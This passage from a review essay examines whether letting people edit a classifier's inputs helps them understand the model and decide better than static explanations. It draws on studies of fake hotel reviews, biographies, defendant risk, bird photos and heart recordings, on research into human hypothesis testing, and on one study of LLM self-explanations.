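How much a person learns from one edit also depends on the kind of rule the classifier uses. In a linear model, raising an attribute always pushes the total in the same direction, whatever the other attributes are. A person who raises one test score and sees "weak reject" become "weak accept" has learned that raising that score moves every applicant's total toward acceptance. In a decision tree, raising A may change the output when C is low and do nothing when C is high, so a person learns much less about other inputs from a single comparison.

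A linear model is also hard to learn from fixed examples. Two applicants in the static set would usually differ in many of the 15 attributes, so a reader can't tell which difference led to the different decisions. Someone who can edit the inputs can change one attribute at a time. This advantage is much smaller with three inputs, because many of the fixed examples will already match in one or two of them.

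The static explanations also differed between experiments. For a decision tree, an answer to "why" can state part of the rule in words, which people can apply to the next case. The bar chart in the admissions experiment showed 15 contributions for one applicant, so people had to compare charts to work out what was general. The plain examples in that experiment may also have been harder to use than necessary, because people scrolled sideways through the applicants. Sixt and colleagues put 50 pictures on one page, sorted by the classifier's output. A sorted table of applicants might have closed part of the gap with probing.

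The pilot for the income experiment also suggests that the form of the rule matters. Mindlin and colleagues first tried a diabetes dataset with 80 computer science students. Every attribute was a number, and the students struggled to remember thresholds that changed from case to case. The researchers switched to the census data because most of its attributes are categories. When an interface seems to teach people a model, it may be succeeding because the model chosen for the experiment was easy to describe.

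The quiz in the admissions experiment also favored the interactive interface. Seven of the 12 questions asked about the effect of changing an attribute. People with the interactive interface had just spent several minutes changing attributes, while people with the static interface never saw one change. The other five questions asked for predictions or comparisons of whole applicants, and would be a fairer test of whether the knowledge carries over. Cheng and colleagues report only the total for all 12 questions. If the whole gain came from the seven questions about changes, probing would have taught people little beyond how to answer what-if questions.

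The higher scores in Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment seem to be due to the interfaces. Mindlin and colleagues argue that we can't conclude this without an initial test, but random assignment makes it unlikely that one group began with much better intuitions than another, and a difference of more than three standard errors is hard to put down to luck. An initial test would have made the estimate more precise and shown how much each person learned.

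These differences make it risky to apply the admissions result to text. A person can test each of the 15 labelled attributes in the admissions task within a few minutes. A hotel review has no such list, and most of the words that influence the classifier will not appear in any given review. The logistic regression in the hotel-review experiment was also linear, but people who probed it without an explanation predicted its outputs little better than chance. Changing one thing at a time may not be enough when there are so many weights to learn.

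## Does editing inputs help people make better decisions?

In two experiments, people who could edit inputs and watch the model respond made decisions about as accurately as people who could only read static explanations. Most of the studies so far tested whether people could predict a model's output or change it, but people usually consult a model to help them make the right decision.

### Why can someone predict a model well and still decide badly?

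Decision accuracy is how often a person's answers match the truth, whereas simulation accuracy is how often they correctly predict the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of reviews. Someone who predicts every output correctly and always adopts it as their own answer has a simulation accuracy of 100% and a decision accuracy of 80%. An expert who ignores the classifier might have a decision accuracy of 95%. But if the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the two will agree on only 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 77%, of reviews.

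Understanding a model can still improve decisions. People who are worse at a task than the model can learn its patterns and imitate it when they can't see its predictions. People who can see a prediction may notice that it depends on something irrelevant, and overrule it. To do this well, they need to understand the subject as well as the model. A moderator may know that a classifier treats "My husband and I" as a sign of a fake review, but still has to judge whether this couple stayed at the hotel.

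Researchers therefore often score people separately on the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong predictions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of decision studies, lists 13 that measured over-reliance and eight that measured under-reliance. When there are only two possible answers, the scores combine like this:

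decision accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − w)

Here p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is how often the person accepts its right predictions, and w is how often the person accepts its wrong ones. If p is above one half, anything that raises a and w by the same amount will raise the person's accuracy, even if they can't tell when the model is wrong.

### How far does static help get people with fake reviews?

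This seems to be most of what happened when Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, gave people static help in spotting fake hotel reviews. They used Ott and colleagues' dataset and a linear classifier with 87% accuracy on held-out reviews. For each form of help, 80 crowdworkers judged 20 reviews each.

| Help | Correct decisions |
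|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlighting | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting helped only slightly without the label. It looks much more useful with the label, but the people who saw both accepted the label on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who accepted a random 78.7% of the labels and reversed the rest would have been right 71.2% of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). The people who saw both did 1.3 points better than that.

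Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random, and even this made people follow the label significantly more often than the label alone did. Telling people that the model was 50% accurate, no better than chance, also had this effect. Following the model was a good idea because it was much more accurate than the participants, and always following it would have scored 87%, but people can follow a model without understanding it.

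Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people to imitate the classifier. Their tutorials used written guidelines, ten example reviews with highlighting, or both. One guideline was that fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation. After the tutorial, with no help on screen, people judged about 60% of reviews correctly, compared with 86.3% for the classifier. No tutorial did significantly better than another, although 90% of the people who got both guidelines and examples called their tutorial useful.

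Accuracy rose to about 70% when people who had taken a tutorial also saw words highlighted during the test, with colours showing which class each word pointed to. Adding the predicted label made no significant difference, perhaps because the colours already revealed it. Lai and colleagues suggested letting people explore the patterns for themselves, and the same three researchers tested that a year later.

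### Did people decide better when they could delete words?

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used one text task and two tasks with tables. In the text task, people read a short online biography and chose whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. In the other two, they saw seven attributes of a defendant, including age, race and criminal history, and predicted either whether the defendant would break the terms of release before trial or would reoffend within two years. The classifiers in all three tasks were linear.

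The researchers also tested people on cases unlike the model's training data. They trained the biography classifier on texts of at least 281 characters and tested people on shorter ones too. They left the youngest defendants (those under 25 in one dataset and under 26 in the other) out of the training data but included them in the test. They expected people to notice more of the model's mistakes on these cases.

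| Task | Unaided people, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | Unaided people, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession from biography | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Static help consisted of the predicted label and highlighting, which for a biography covered the ten most important words. Interactive help included all of this and also let people delete any word, or put it back, and see the new prediction. They could change how many words were highlighted and search a table of word weights. In the defendant tasks, they could change any of the seven attributes.

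Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups of 216. The groups differed in whether they had static help, interactive help or no help during training and during the test. The unaided group worked through two training examples, and the other groups worked through five or six. Everyone then decided 20 cases, half of them unfamiliar.

For biographies, the three groups that saw the model's prediction during the test did better on familiar cases than the three that didn't (p < 0.001). The pattern on short biographies was almost the same. Whether the help was static or interactive made no significant difference. No group did as well as the classifier alone on either long or short biographies.

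Understanding the classifier could have helped people by giving them something to imitate or by letting them catch its mistakes, and the results cover both. One group explored the classifier during their own training but had no help in the test, so they could benefit only by imitating what they had learned. They did no better than the group that had trained with static highlighting. Another group could delete words throughout, which could have helped them catch mistakes, but they accepted wrong predictions about as often as people with static help.

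In the defendant tasks, no form of help significantly changed people's accuracy. Copying the model's predictions would have helped little. For young defendants in the release task, the model was right less often than unaided people were.

Each group made 2,160 decisions on familiar cases. If those decisions were independent, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between two groups in the biography task, after allowing for comparisons among all six groups. It could have missed a gain of two or three points. Such a gain would also have required more time, since people in the interactive groups took a median of 12 minutes and the others took seven.

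The interactive display may also have made the edits nearly redundant, because the table beside the biography already listed the weight each deletion would remove. A participant who deleted "taught" would learn whether the label flipped, but little else. Participants also couldn't replace or add words, which people in the hotel-review experiment could do, so they saw only how the classifier behaved with less text.

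### Did exploring the model make people more biased?

In both defendant tasks, people who could explore during the test were more likely than people with static assistance to call their assistance useful, although their decisions were no better. In the biography task, the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.6).

More worryingly, exploring seemed to change what people paid attention to. After the two defendant tasks, Liu and colleagues asked participants which three attributes had mattered most. In the release task, people who had used interactive help named age and type of offence more often than the others did, and prior convictions less often. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often, and the seriousness of the charge less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that exploring may reinforce people's existing biases, though they call the observation preliminary.

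The evidence for this is thin. The researchers didn't measure anyone's beliefs beforehand, and participants who said that race mattered didn't necessarily decide unfairly. In the reoffending data, race was among the three attributes most strongly correlated with the outcome. Some participants may have changed a defendant's race, seen the prediction move, and correctly concluded that the classifier used race. If so, they learned something true about the model, then applied it to decisions in which many people would say race should play no part. The result for the release task is harder to explain this way, because prior convictions were among that task's three most predictive attributes.

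### What if people choose where a classifier looks?

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, tested a different kind of editing with photographs of birds. Their classifier finds the 50 training images most similar to a photograph, divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, and compares squares from the grid with the matching parts of those images. People in the interactive condition could choose which squares it compared and then saw its new prediction, with new matching examples as the explanation. In one case, the classifier predicted summer tanager when it compared only squares from the bird's body. When a user added the beak, the prediction changed to cardinal, which was correct.

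People edited which regions of the photograph counted in the explanation, but the photograph stayed the same, so they couldn't ask what the classifier would do with a different bird. This study is therefore a weaker test of probing than one in which people rewrite a review.

The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, had to accept or reject the classifier's original predictions. These were wrong for half of the 600 photographs, so guessing would score 50%. The participants made 1,400 decisions in batches of 20.

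| Condition | Decisions | Correct overall | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 560 | 72.68% | 85.21% | 60.13% |
| Interactive | 840 | 73.57% | 86.79% | 59.39% |

The difference of 0.9 points is far from statistically significant (p = 0.749). Based on the spread of scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +6 points, so a useful gain remains possible. The true interval is probably wider, because the published test statistic matches a calculation that treats the 70 batches as coming from 70 different people, when 18 people produced them all.

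In both conditions, people accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a reason by sorting the interactive decisions according to how the classifier had responded to the user's choice of squares:

| Original prediction | After the user's choice of squares | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% |
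| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.43% |

People seem to have treated a prediction as more likely to be right if it stayed the same after their edits. This is reasonable when the model is right, but a model can also keep giving the same wrong answer, and in those cases people did little better than chance. The photographs in each row differ, though, and some birds may look so much like another species that people would have accepted the wrong label anyway.

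Nguyen and colleagues think the task may have left little for users to fix, since the birds were mostly centred and easy to see. Sometimes no choice of squares could have helped, because the right species wasn't among the similar images the classifier had retrieved.

### Could physicians catch a model's mistakes by editing heart recordings?

Participants who know the subject should be more likely to catch mistakes. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a study in which 11 physicians and three medical students looked at recordings of single heartbeats. A neural network had sorted the recordings into normal beats and three kinds of irregular beat.

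Each participant used three displays and saw 12 beats in each. The baseline showed the prediction, its probability and LIME highlighting. Another display showed the 50 training beats that the network treated as most similar. The last added an editor that let people stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the recording and see how the output changed. The researchers counted how often participants agreed with the prediction.

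| Prediction | LIME baseline | Similar beats | Similar beats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With LIME, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones, and seven of the 14 persuaded themselves that a correct first impression was wrong. Over-reliance fell sharply when participants could see similar beats, but adding the editor did not lower it further.

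These are rates of agreement, and "not sure" counted as not agreeing, so the drop from 73% to 48% doesn't mean people reached the right diagnosis that much more often. Each figure for wrong predictions is based on only 56 judgments. Participants also always used the editor last, when they may have been more practised or more tired.

Ten participants used the editor to test a specific idea. One physician suspected that the network had called a beat irregular because it was narrow. When the physician stretched the beat, the output moved towards normal, as expected. The physician then felt surer of the network's original prediction, and later explained, "If I can predict what's going to happen I'm more likely to be confident". But anticipating the output correctly shows only that the physician understood the network, which could be relying on narrowness and still be wrong about this beat.

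### What can decision scores show about understanding?

A person can learn a lot about a model without making better decisions. Suppose someone has worked out every pattern in the fake-review classifier but, like most people, can't otherwise tell a fake review from a genuine one. With the prediction on screen, the best this person can do is copy it, and someone who knows nothing about the classifier can do the same. So finding no gain in decision accuracy doesn't show that participants learned nothing by exploring.

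The biography task is a fairer test, because people know things about professions that a list of word weights leaves out. Someone who found that "taught" pushes the classifier towards "teacher" could overrule it when the biography also mentions a PhD and a university post. Over-reliance did not drop in that task, which is modest evidence that probing the classifier taught people little they could use. It is weaker evidence about probing in general, because deleting a word could add little to the table of weights.

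Even if people made more accurate decisions after editing inputs, they might only have become more willing to follow the model. To count as evidence of understanding, the gain in accuracy should appear on the cases the model gets wrong, without an equal loss on the cases it gets right.

Newer studies of what-if features do not settle whether editing inputs improves people's decisions. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used interactive counterfactuals in a game, but to study their effect on trust. *Interactivity x Explainability* had 24 participants and used mock-up explanations. The 2026 review of decision studies found that most explanations researchers test are still lists of features or examples.

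A more informative experiment would have the same people explore a model, predict its output on some new cases, and then make decisions on other cases with its prediction in view. If exploring improved their predictions but not their decisions, they would have understood the model without knowing enough about the subject to correct it. In the admissions experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested only what people knew about the model, and didn't ask them to decide which applicants deserved a place.

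## Why do people often learn little from their own queries?

People can make only a few queries. They don't always choose queries that would correct their mistakes, and they sometimes draw the wrong conclusions from the answers. Querying a classifier is a kind of experimentation, so how much people learn depends on how well they experiment. Psychologists have studied this skill for decades, mostly with tasks much simpler than predicting what a text classifier will do.

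### How many queries would it take?

As in the decision-tree example, a person can find a single cut-off in a ten-step range with only about four queries by repeatedly halving the range, provided the other inputs stay fixed.

Someone who wants to know what each word of a 150-word review contributes can delete the words one at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, which takes 150 queries. A review has no numeric scale, so they can't shorten the search by repeatedly halving a range. Participants in the hotel-review experiment made about 7.5 edits per review, enough to test about one word in 20.

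Deleting words in bulk would be faster than deleting them one at a time if a single word decided the prediction. With a 150-word review, a person could delete half the words, see whether the prediction changed, and keep narrowing down until they found the word, within eight queries. But when many words each count a little, deleting 75 of them shows only their combined effect.

Learning the whole classifier takes far more queries. Suppose a linear classifier has weights for 5,000 words, plus a constant. Each confidence reading gives one equation in these 5,001 unknowns, so finding them all takes at least 5,001 queries. Participants saw about 225 inputs in the whole session, too few to recover this classifier exactly even with a perfect memory and a computer. They wouldn't need every weight to predict well, because common words matter in more reviews than rare ones. But they would still have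 to find the common words that matter and remember which class each one makes more likely.

### Who asks the questions behind an explanation?

The global cues came from a linear student model, which Arora and colleagues fitted to BERT's predictions on about 13,700 reviews, roughly 60 times as many inputs as a participant saw. The participants' inputs were also variations on only 30 reviews, while the student model's inputs came from thousands of separate reviews.

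Each of those predictions answers a what-if question about how BERT would label a review. Fitting the student combines the answers, so we can read the list as a summary of far more queries than a person could make. Explanation and probing would then differ partly in who makes the queries. This may also be why people who had seen the list flipped BERT's predictions more often than people who had only probed.

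The choice of inputs also matters. The LIME run used 5,000 altered copies, about 22 times as many inputs as a hotel-review participant saw, but all were versions of one text, so the scores may be little help with the next review.

The list also saves people the work of combining the answers. A participant given all 13,700 reviews with BERT's predictions would have had the same evidence as the student, but almost certainly wouldn't have extracted the same 40 words from it.

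Editing can help with one weakness of a summary like this. The student learned from unedited reviews, so it may give a large weight to a word that BERT ignores but that often appears alongside words BERT responds to. If guests who write "anniversary" usually also write "husband", for example, the student may give the weight to the wrong word. A person with query access could insert each of the 40 words into a review and see how BERT's confidence changes. This takes only 40 queries per review, and repeating it on two or three reviews would show which words can be relied on.

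The existing records could also show whether participants lacked evidence or failed to use it. Arora and colleagues could fit a separate linear student model to the 225 or so inputs each participant saw. If these models predicted BERT well on new reviews, the participants had enough evidence but didn't use it fully. If the models predicted poorly, even a perfect reasoner who relied on word weights would have struggled.

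### Do people test the cases that could prove them wrong?

In a task the psychologist Wason devised in 1960, people learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and they could ask whether other sets of three numbers fit it too. Many guessed that the numbers had to increase by 2 and proposed sets such as 6, 8, 10. The answer was always yes, and they grew confident. But the rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so every set that fitted their guess also fitted the rule. They could have discovered the mistake only by trying a set they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7.

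People mostly examine cases that they expect to have the property they are interested in, a habit that Klayman and Ha (1987) call the positive test strategy in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. This could easily happen with a classifier. Suppose a participant thinks that mentioning a husband makes a review look fake. They delete "husband" from several reviews labelled fake, and the classifier's confidence drops each time. If the classifier responds to any travelling companion, these edits will never reveal it. Changing "husband" to "colleague" would reveal it, because the confidence would not drop as the participant expects.

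Klayman and Ha don't regard positive testing as a simple bias, because it is often the quickest way to find a mistake. They compare the chance that a positive test exposes an error, z⁺, with the chance that a negative test does, z⁻. A negative test examines a case that the person expects to lack the property. If the hypothesis picks out about the right share of cases, p, then

z⁺ = z⁻ · (1 − p) / p

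Positive tests are much better at exposing errors when the property is rare. Suppose a filter flags 10% of reviews, and a person's hypothesis also picks out 10%. A positive test is then nine times as likely as a negative one to show that the hypothesis is wrong. For instance, if the filter doesn't flag 45 of every 100 reviews the hypothesis picks out, it flags only five of every 100 the hypothesis leaves out.

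The hotel reviews were half fake and half genuine, and the classifiers labelled most of them correctly, so p was close to one half and positive tests had no such advantage. A participant who relied on positive tests would have missed about half of the available corrections.

The names of the classes may have reduced the problem. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenters labelled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fitted the rule. People still ran mostly positive tests, but they ran them for both labels, and many more of them found the rule. People can likewise form ideas about both "fake" and "genuine".

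The payments may have made people learn even less. Klayman and Ha cite experiments suggesting that people care more about repeating a success when they are rewarded for each one than when they are rewarded only for finding the rule. Hotel-review participants earned 20 cents each time they flipped the prediction and nothing for working out why an edit had succeeded. Editing also stopped as soon as the prediction flipped, so someone who had changed five words could not go back and find out which of them had caused the flip. Klayman and Ha add that people test more widely when they have plenty of opportunities and no pressure to reach a quick verdict, but these participants had three minutes per review.

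We can't be sure that participants tested in this way, because Arora and colleagues did not record what people expected from each edit. Later research is also more favourable about how people choose queries. In *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis found that people prefer queries that decide between two possibilities over queries that bear on all the possibilities at once. They think this challenges the view that confirmation bias cripples people's learning. But deciding between two possibilities at a time could still be slow with text, where a confidence score may have dozens of possible causes.

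### Is it enough to change one thing at a time?

Most adults seem to know that they should change one thing at a time. In the bird study in *Interactivity x Explainability*, people could use six menus, one for each part of the bird, to alter a picture. In 61 of 72 trials, they usually made one edit and undid it before trying the next.

Each of the six menus had two options, so there were 2⁶ = 64 possible pictures. A person who changes one part of the original at a time sees seven of them, including the original. That is enough to work out the model's scores for the other 57 if changing a given part always shifts the score by the same amount, but not if, for example, the effect of a red wing depends on the colour of the head.

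Changing one input at a time can even make inputs that matter seem irrelevant. The invented decision tree from earlier gives a certain output whenever A is above 5 and C is at most 3. If someone starts with A at 2 and C at 8, raising A alone does nothing because C is too high, and lowering C alone does nothing because A is too low. The person may conclude that neither input matters, even though changing both would have produced the output.

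A review that mentions a husband twice can also mislead a participant. If one mention is enough to produce the classifier's prediction, deleting either one barely changes its confidence, and the participant may wrongly drop the idea that mentioning a husband matters.

*Interactivity x Explainability* recommends limiting users to one edit at a time, because 11 of its 24 participants struggled to separate the effects of several changes. This would make each result easier to interpret but hide all combined effects. It might be better to start people with single edits and let them make two at once later.

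### Can people make use of a good answer?

People learn little from even a well-chosen query if they don't know what to conclude from it. Meng and Xu, in *Leveraging Thinking to Facilitate Causal Learning from Intervention*, gave children aged about five to seven puzzles in which choosing a query and drawing a conclusion from it can be measured separately. Each puzzle had three light bulbs and two diagrams showing how they might be connected. The child could turn on one bulb and then had to say which diagram was right.

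For example, one diagram might show bulb X turning on Y, which in turn turns on Z. The other might show X turning on both Y and Z directly. Turning on X lights all three bulbs under either diagram, so the child can't learn which diagram is correct. Turning on Y would tell them, because it lights Z only under the first diagram.

Researchers measure the difference as expected information gain:

EIG = H − Σ P(o) · H(o)

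H is the uncertainty before the query, P(o) is the probability of outcome o, and H(o) is the uncertainty that remains after it. With two equally likely diagrams, H is 1 bit. Turning on X leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0. Turning on Y reduces it to 0, a gain of 1 bit. A positive tester favours X because turning it on produces the most visible effects.

Only one bulb in each puzzle was informative, so children choosing at random would have picked it 33% of the time. In an earlier study that served as the baseline, children picked it 39% of the time. If they had drawn the right conclusion whenever they picked it, and guessed otherwise, they would have chosen the correct diagram about 70% of the time. They chose it 54% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Choosing uninformative bulbs therefore lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points,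 and failing to use the informative answers lowered it by about another 16.

Meng and Xu asked another group to explain why they had chosen, or were about to choose, a bulb. These children did not choose significantly better bulbs, but they identified 67% of the diagrams correctly. A third group, who only had to name the bulb, identified 61%, which was not significantly lower. So explaining may have helped, or drawing the children's attention to what they were doing may have been enough.

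Adults would find these puzzles easier, but they face the same problem when the model is complicated. An edit also changes the confidence score more when the review is borderline, so a person who compares edits by the size of the drop will overrate words that happened to appear in borderline reviews. One simple remedy to test is having participants write down, before each edit, what they expect to happen and why.

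### Does it help to choose one's own examples?

In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) compared people who chose their own examples with people who were given some. They also included "yoked" participants, who each saw the exact sequence of examples someone else had chosen. Yoking separates the benefit of choosing examples from the benefit of seeing good ones.

In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank repeated the experiment online. Participants saw drawings of television antennas that varied in size and angle, and had to learn which of two channels each one received. In the first experiment, the channel depended on a single cut-off in either size or angle. The active group designed 96 antennas and saw the channel for each, while the passive group saw 96 that a program generated at random. Both groups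 then named the channel for antennas they hadn't chosen.

In the replication, the 25 active learners were more accurate than the 27 passive ones (p = 0.004). The gap was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen active learner would outscore a randomly chosen passive one about 70% of the time in the replication and 63% in the original.

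A second experiment, with 196 participants, included yoked learners, who saw examples that other participants had chosen. The yoked learners did worse than the people who chose the examples, although both had the same information. So the advantage of choosing did not come only from better examples.

Markant and Gureckis's explanation is that people choose examples to test their own current idea. Someone who suspects a cut-off at medium size will design a medium-sized antenna. A yoked partner who is thinking about angle sees the same antenna but learns little from it. MacDonald and Frank also found that people who designed antennas closer to the true cut-off were more accurate on the test. Better queries may have helped them learn, but it could also be that people who had nearly worked out the rule knew where to look.

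These results are more favorable to probing than those of the abstract-rules experiment, in which choosing half of the inputs brought no reliable gain. Participants in the antenna experiment made 96 choices rather than 12. Those choices involved only two features, both visible, and the output depended on just one of them.

The evidence is less clear when the rule combines both features. Markant and Gureckis found no benefit from choosing, but MacDonald and Frank did. MacDonald and Frank link the original failure to a mismatch between the rule and the ideas people brought to the task. People who expect a cut-off on size or angle will design antennas to find it, and those antennas may reveal little about a rule that trades one feature off against the other.

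This problem seems likely with hotel reviews, because the classifiers respond to patterns that people miss. Participants' first ideas are probably poor, and edits that test poor ideas often won't change the prediction. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012), a review of the research, says that control over their own learning lets people concentrate on information they don't yet have, but that the limits of this advantage are poorly understood.

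People may also prefer queries that don't help them learn. *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) reports that people favored queries with unpredictable answers over informative ones. For example, it can be hard to predict how a review classifier will label a bizarre sentence, but seeing the label may not help anyone decide between explanations of how the classifier works.

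Other studies of active learning have produced mixed results. *The influence of sense of agency on learning structured regularities* (2026) reports that an active group learned an artificial grammar more accurately than a passive group, but the difference between groups accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The gap did not change reliably over eight blocks of trials. It might have widened if active learners had been collecting steadily better evidence, so their advantage may come from greater attention or motivation instead. In *Word learning from a tablet app* (2020), toddlers who chose which objects they would hear named did worse than toddlers who heard the names another child had chosen.

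#### Should people watch before they choose?

In another experiment, MacDonald and Frank tested whether the order matters. Some participants designed antennas in the first block and saw random ones in the second, while others did the reverse. People who saw random antennas first improved more from the first block to the second, and they designed more useful antennas than people who designed first. The benefit seemed smaller for the rule that combined size and angle, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

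A sensible explanation is that watching gives people ideas worth testing. Similarly, successful participants in the income experiment usually began by asking which attributes mattered most before asking what-if questions. Participants in the hotel-review experiment had to start editing with the very first review. They might have edited more usefully after reading 20 or 30 reviews with the classifier's predictions, which would be easy to test.

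### Do aids to exploration improve understanding?

If people choose poor queries, a program could suggest better ones. One kind of suggestion is the counterfactual explanation, which shows a change to the input that would have produced a different output. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced a game-like framework for testing these explanations. Participants repeatedly choose inputs and see the results, either with or without counterfactual explanations.

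A counterfactual explanation is in effect a query that the program has already run and found to change the output, so it saves the person many edits that change nothing. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* reports a proof-of-concept study of how much such explanations help compared with no explanation. The task measures how useful the explanations are for improving people's choices. Because people could do well by copying each suggestion, this is closer to an editing score than to a measure of how well they predict a model's output on new cases.

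It also isn't obvious which suggested counterfactuals help people learn most. A counterfactual very close to the original input isolates what matters but may describe a case that never occurs in practice, while one restricted to realistic cases may change several things at once. The Alien Zoo researchers compared the two kinds in a separate study.

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) tested interactivity on a larger scale, with 605 people and four web tutorials on topics such as fairness and how language models complete sentences. One group used the interactive version, in which readers could change settings and see the result. Another read the same explanations in a PDF, and a third got no tutorial. Everyone answered questions about realistic cases before and after, and rated their own knowledge of AI.

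Zhao and colleagues' direct comparison of the groups doesn't show an advantage for interactive simulations over the PDF, although they conclude that the simulations effectively improve AI literacy. After adjusting for earlier scores, PDF readers scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.642). The standard error was 0.03, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 lower to 0.05 higher for PDF readers. Self-ratings were almost identical in the two groups.

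The favourable conclusion relies largely on gains within each group. On the tutorial about datasets, for example, the interactive group's score rose from 0.53 to 0.67 (p < 0.001), but the score of people with no tutorial rose nearly as much, from 0.46 to 0.58.

That also limits what we can conclude from the tie between the two tutorials. The group with no tutorial scored only 0.04 below the interactive group, which was not significant either. A test that can barely distinguish people who studied from people who didn't is unlikely to detect a difference between two ways of studying. The questions on other topics were more sensitive. On those, the group with no tutorial scored 0.14 below the interactive group (p = 0.001), while the PDF group scored 0.06 below it, which was not significant.

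People who interacted more did not reliably learn more. Zhao and colleagues counted each person's actions and found that, after controlling for time spent, most correlations between these counts and improvement were weak. The tutorials taught general ideas about AI, so the study can't show whether interaction helps people predict a particular model's behavior.

*Interactivity x Explainability* mainly measured how people felt about the explanations. Each of the 24 participants tried three types of image explanation in four versions: static, with a filter that hid less important parts, with labels that appeared under the cursor, and with the editing menus. They had about two minutes for each.

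Participants significantly preferred the labels to both the static version and the editing menus. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. In interviews, 20 people said that editing was useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, but 12 found it overwhelming. The published results are ratings, preferences and comments, so any gain they show is in satisfaction, and that gain came from the labels, which don't involve editing the input.

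The researchers also warn that people might keep editing until an explanation agrees with what they already believed. Testing people's predictions on new pictures would reveal this, because those who had only confirmed their own ideas would give wrong answers confidently.

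## Do the findings carry over to language models?

The evidence so far fits the older findings, but it is indirect. In one experiment, GPT-4's own explanations improved people's predictions of its answers by only two percentage points. In another, an automated investigator that could already question a language model gained little on average from tools for inspecting the model's internals. Neither experiment compared people who could query a language model freely with people who read a static explanation, so neither shows whether people learn more from querying or from reading.

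Anyone who can type a question has query access to a large language model, without needing a special tool such as Prospector. They can also ask the model why it gave an answer and get a reason in plain English. This makes the four conditions harder to keep separate. To let one group probe the model without explanations, researchers would have to forbid that question or filter the replies.

Unlike LIME scores, which come from testing the classifier, a language model's explanation of its own answer is more output from the same model, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer. It could still help people predict the model's answers, and researchers can test whether it does.

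Nobody can predict a language model's 300-word reply word for word, so researchers often test people's predictions on questions with a yes-or-no answer. A study that lets participants query the model freely would also have to stop them from typing in the test question and copying the reply.

### Do a model's own explanations help people predict it?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with counterfactual simulation, in which participants saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to an altered version. They took the questions from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that require some factual reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

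Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways. For three of them, a language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3) wrote a follow-up question whose answer it thought it could guess from the original answer. The other four draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation:

- A presupposition flip changes something the question takes for granted. A question about whether the king of France visited Berlin becomes one about a president, supposing that France had no king.
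- A lexical substitution swaps the key term for a related one, such as "sports car" for "car".
- A scalar adjustment changes the strength of a word, such as "all birds" to "some birds".
- Contextualisation adds a fact, as in "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"

The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, they made predictions without an explanation. In the second, they saw the same material along with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification given after the answer. They had to choose yes or no every time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could not ask GPT-4 anything, so the two phases correspond to cells A and B of the grid.

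| Alteration | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Follow-up by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flip | 36% | 40% |
| Contextualisation | 76% | 82% |
| Lexical substitution | 76% | 80% |
| Scalar adjustment | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so each phase has about 700 predictions. If those predictions were independent, the overall gain of two points would be less than one standard error. Some of the gain could also come from people reading the questions a second time. This result is too weak to support Hong and Roth's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models.

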